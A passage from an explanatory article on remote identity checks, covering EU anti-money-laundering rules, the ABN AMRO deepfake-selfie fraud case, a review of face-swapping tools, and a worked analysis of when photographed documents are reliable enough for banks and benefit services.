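European law puts more weight on signed data. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from 10 July 2027, firms can verify a person with an identity document, plus information from independent sources where relevant, or with an electronic identity that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" level of assurance. Unlike a directive, the regulation applies directly in every member state, so a method like VideoIdent will no longer depend mainly on how one country interprets its own law.

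The regulation leaves the details to technical standards, which the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority had to draft by July 2026 for the European Commission to adopt. An early draft, on which the European Banking Authority consulted in March 2025, would require firms to check remote customers using an electronic identity. A firm could examine a document remotely instead only if the electronic identity was unavailable or the firm could not reasonably expect the customer to provide one.

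A firm that used this exception would have to confirm that the applicant is the person pictured, encrypt the connection and stop if it failed. When it saw only a reproduction, it would also have to check security features such as holograms where possible.

The early draft would therefore allow photographed documents only as an exception, and how many applicants that exception covers depends on how regulators interpret "reasonably". It will cover most applicants if a bank may excuse anyone who finds the electronic method inconvenient, but few if the bank may excuse only people whose country offers no suitable electronic identity.

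The EU's digital identity wallet is supposed to make the exception small. The wallet is a phone app that presents signed data, as a mobile driver's licence does. Every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026. Banks must accept the wallets by the end of 2027, more than five months after the new anti-money-laundering rules take effect.

The duty to offer a wallet doesn't require anyone to use it. Adoption will probably be slow, as it has been for mobile licences in the United States and for the chip in German identity cards. If the wallet spreads at that pace, European banks will still handle many photographs of documents in 2028.

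### The ABN AMRO accounts

In June 2026 the Amsterdam District Court sentenced a 34-year-old man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening bank accounts in other people's names. He opened 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO during 2025, according to *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NOS. Press reports of the trial in March put the number at 46.

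The identity documents belonged to real people. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that the man found some on social media and got others through an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam that asked anyone interested for a copy of their ID. The bank's check compared a document with a selfie, and he passed it with doctored images of his own face.

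At ABN AMRO the portraits were genuine and the selfies were false, the reverse of the morphing attack on passports. Brightside, a company that sells security training, reports in *Deepfake Bank Fraud* that the man merged his features with each victim's photograph, so that the result resembled the portrait closely enough for the software to accept it. How he got the images into the bank's system is not public.

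The fraud came to light because one application paired a woman's document with a selfie that showed a man. Brightside reports that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch, while Dutch News doesn't specify who did. The bank found the other accounts only after this mistake, which a more careful fraudster would have avoided. The man denied knowing about the deepfakes and told the court that someone else had made them by taking over his computer remotely. Several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had sent money to some of the accounts.

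Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that fraudsters used the accounts for helpdesk fraud, in which a caller posing as bank staff persuades people to move their savings. Privacy Nieuws' *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court ordered the man to pay the bank just over €13,000. That is about €280 per account, but it compensates the bank, so it is a poor estimate of what the callers' victims lost.

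Accounts of the case often focus on deepfakes, but the check of the photographed document failed too. People who answered the advertisement sent the man copies of their passports and kept the originals. If the bank had required him to hold each passport against his phone and had tested whether its chip was a clone, the copies would have been useless. He would have needed the passport itself or a way to relay messages to its chip.

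ABN AMRO asks existing customers who need to confirm their identity to scan the document and its chip and take a selfie, according to its *Providing your ID*. The reports of the trial mention only the document and the selfie. When the bank introduced sign-up by phone in 2015, it also asked for a payment of one cent through the Dutch iDEAL system, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Such a payment shows that the applicant controls another bank account, which someone can't show with a false face. BaFin wanted a similar transfer in Germany in 2016 but dropped the requirement.

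Brightside also describes a case in Hong Kong, where police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had used 21 stolen identity cards in 44 account applications, again pairing genuine cards with false faces. About 30 applications succeeded, or roughly 68%. That is far above the 10% that NIST tolerates for forged documents, though detected groups are not a random sample of those who try.

### Face-swapping tools

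The ABN AMRO and Hong Kong cases show that false faces have passed real checks, but not how easily other criminals could do the same. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) addresses that question by reviewing 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for injecting video into a device. The researchers collected the tools from hidden forums, Telegram channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

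Only five of the 17 tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into a live check. Six preserved fine facial expressions, and two handled difficult lighting better, mainly in still or recorded material. About 11 were meant for entertainment or creative work. The injection tools ranged from free to about $3,000. The researchers concluded that most seem unlikely to reliably defeat a modern check that uses unpredictable prompts and tests the app's integrity.

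The Forum did not test these tools against banks, though press accounts may give that impression. Its findings on face swapping rest on claims in the tools' own websites and documentation. These may overstate what the tools can do, because sellers exaggerate, or understate it, because the seller of a tool for making jokes has no reason to advertise that it can get past a bank. The review's summary is also worded more strongly than the rest of the review. It describes identity as "synthetic, scalable and weaponizable", although only three of 17 tools had the combination of features that worried the researchers most.

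The sample is more than a year and a half old, and the Forum expected face swaps to improve within 12 to 15 months. The Forum's description of the tools' weak points may stay accurate longer than its counts. The tools tended to respond late to prompts, blend badly at the edges of the face and fail when the light changed. A liveness check that makes unpredictable requests and varies the light exploits all three weaknesses.

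Companies that sell identity checks publish more alarming figures. Brightside, which doesn't sell deepfake detection, cites an industry figure that about one in five biometric fraud attempts involve deepfakes, but warns that such numbers come mostly from firms with a reason to make the threat look large. Like Sumsub's count of AI-made documents, the figure covers only detected attempts.

### The argument over photographs

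Critics say these cases confirm what Musielak wrote after he made his passport with ChatGPT, that image-based checks no longer prove anything. They argue that a photograph was always a weak substitute for the document itself, and that banks could rely on it only because a good forgery took skill. Image generators and template sites have removed the need for that skill, and face-swapping tools are doing the same for selfies. In the critics' view, better detectors would help only temporarily, because each new generator produces forgeries that are new to the detectors.

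Defenders mainly reply that no bank relies on the picture alone. Suppose a document check accepts 10% of forgeries, a test of the applicant's device misses 30% of forgers, and a search for similar applications misses 40%. If the three fail independently, 1.2% of forgeries get through. If the checks wrongly reject 5%, 2% and 1% of honest customers, the bank turns away about 8%. The best independent entry in the 2025 identity-card competition had to reject 23% of genuine documents to get a similar result from the picture alone.

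This argument is weak because it assumes the tests work independently. A forger who uses an ordinary phone and a fresh background for every application passes the second and third tests each time, so the bank again accepts 10%. Layers help most against careless criminals and those who work in bulk, who are probably the majority. If Brightside is right that every selfie in the ABN AMRO applications contained some of the same man's face, software that compared new customers with one another might have linked some of the 47 accounts. However, blending would have weakened the resemblance, and many customers would object to a bank searching their faces.

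Defenders also point out that many criminals use genuine stolen documents, and that banning photographs would not stop them. This is true of someone who has stolen a passport, because the bank depends on the face comparison whichever method it uses. But requiring the chip would exclude everyone who has only a picture of somebody else's passport. Hotels, landlords and employers routinely collect such pictures, so there are probably far more stolen pictures of documents than stolen documents.

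### People without a chip or a phone

The defenders' third argument, and the hardest to answer, is that a bank that accepts only signed data turns away people whose documents have no signed chip or whose phones can't read one. They are likely to include many older, poorer and recently arrived customers, who have the fewest alternatives.

NIST's guidelines encourage services to accept different documents and to offer both remote and on-site checks. A trained "trusted referee" can decide cases that the normal process can't handle, such as when the names on two documents differ because of a recent marriage. An "applicant reference" can vouch for someone who is homeless or caught in an emergency.

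They also require the options to provide comparable assurance overall, a condition that banks and websites often ignore. A photograph therefore can't be an easy substitute for reading a chip. A person without a chip would instead visit a branch, kiosk or post office, or have a video call with a trained agent, combined with checks that make up for what the chip would have shown.

Sending applicants to a clerk costs money and inconveniences the people who were supposed to benefit. If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants couldn't use signed data and each needed 15 minutes with a clerk, the service would need 500 hours of staff time, and someone in a remote village might need a day off work. A post office or library that checks documents for several services could reduce both the expense and the inconvenience. An automatic photograph check looks much cheaper, but the honest applicants it rejects by mistake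 would also have to see a clerk.

### When a photographed document fails

That comparison suggests a way to test whether a service can rely on photographed documents. The service decides how much fraud it can permit, then sets its detector strictly enough to stay within that limit. If the detector rejects too many genuine customers at that setting, the service cannot rely on photographed documents.

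The APCER a service needs is the number of forgeries it can afford to accept divided by the number it receives. Take Incode's result from the 2025 open track, an equal error rate of 6.36% and 23% of genuine documents rejected at an APCER of 1%. For the limit on rejections, take the 10% that NIST allows. The numbers of forgeries below are assumptions, for services that each receive 10,000 applications:

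| Service | Forgeries received | Forgeries it can accept | APCER needed | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value account | 100 | 10 | 10% | Under 630 (about 6%) |
| Bank account | 100 | 1 | 1% | About 2,280 (23%) |
| Government benefit | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | More than 2,180 (over 23%) |

The low-value account might be a prepaid card that holds at most $150. Ten false accounts would cost its provider $1,500 if each forger took the full amount, and the provider may accept that to avoid losing customers. The photograph passes the test, but only while forgeries are rare. If forgers sent 1,000 pictures instead of 100, the provider would need an APCER of 1% to keep false accounts to ten, and the card would fail the test for the same reason as the bank account.

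Forgers have a reason to send more pictures, because at OnlyFake's bulk price and a 6% success rate, each accepted picture would cost them about $24, far less than the card can hold. If the service also checks the face, the device and the records, the forger needs a complete synthetic identity, which costs $200, more than the card can hold.

A full bank account can do much more damage because criminals can use it to receive the savings of phone scam victims. At an APCER of 1%, the detector turns away nearly a quarter of honest customers. Defenders say layered checks could reduce this to a tolerable level if the checks are independent, so the bank account is the contested case. A bank can reasonably argue for using the photograph as one signal among several, but not as the main evidence.

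The government benefit fails most clearly. It pays out repeatedly, which attracts organised fraud. No published result for this detector reaches 0.2%, so the true rejection rate is higher than 23%. The acceptable rejection rate should also be lower than for a bank, because a rejected customer can try another bank, but a person whose unemployment claim fails cannot apply elsewhere and may miss the rent while waiting for a review. The burden may also fall unevenly across racial and ethnic groups, as it did with most of the commercial products in the earlier US research.

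These figures probably overstate how well photograph checks detect forgeries, since the competition included no injected files and the leading open-track score was much worse the following year. A service that holds its APCER to 1% on last year's forgeries also can't assume the same rate on this year's.

The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a better limit would be the share of customers who can't use signed data. If 20% of applicants have no chip, suitable phone or wallet, a service that required signed data would send 2,000 of 10,000 people to a clerk. A photograph check strict enough for a bank account would send about 2,280 and would still accept a forgery. By this measure, photograph checks remain useful in countries where most people have no signed document they can present online, but they lose their advantage as chips and wallets spread, even if image generators never improve.

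A larger gap in the test is that it counts only forged documents. The passports sent to the fake landlord in Amsterdam were real, so a perfect forgery detector would have accepted all of them. A bank that applies the test has to count every fraudulent application it accepts, including those with a genuine document and a fake face.
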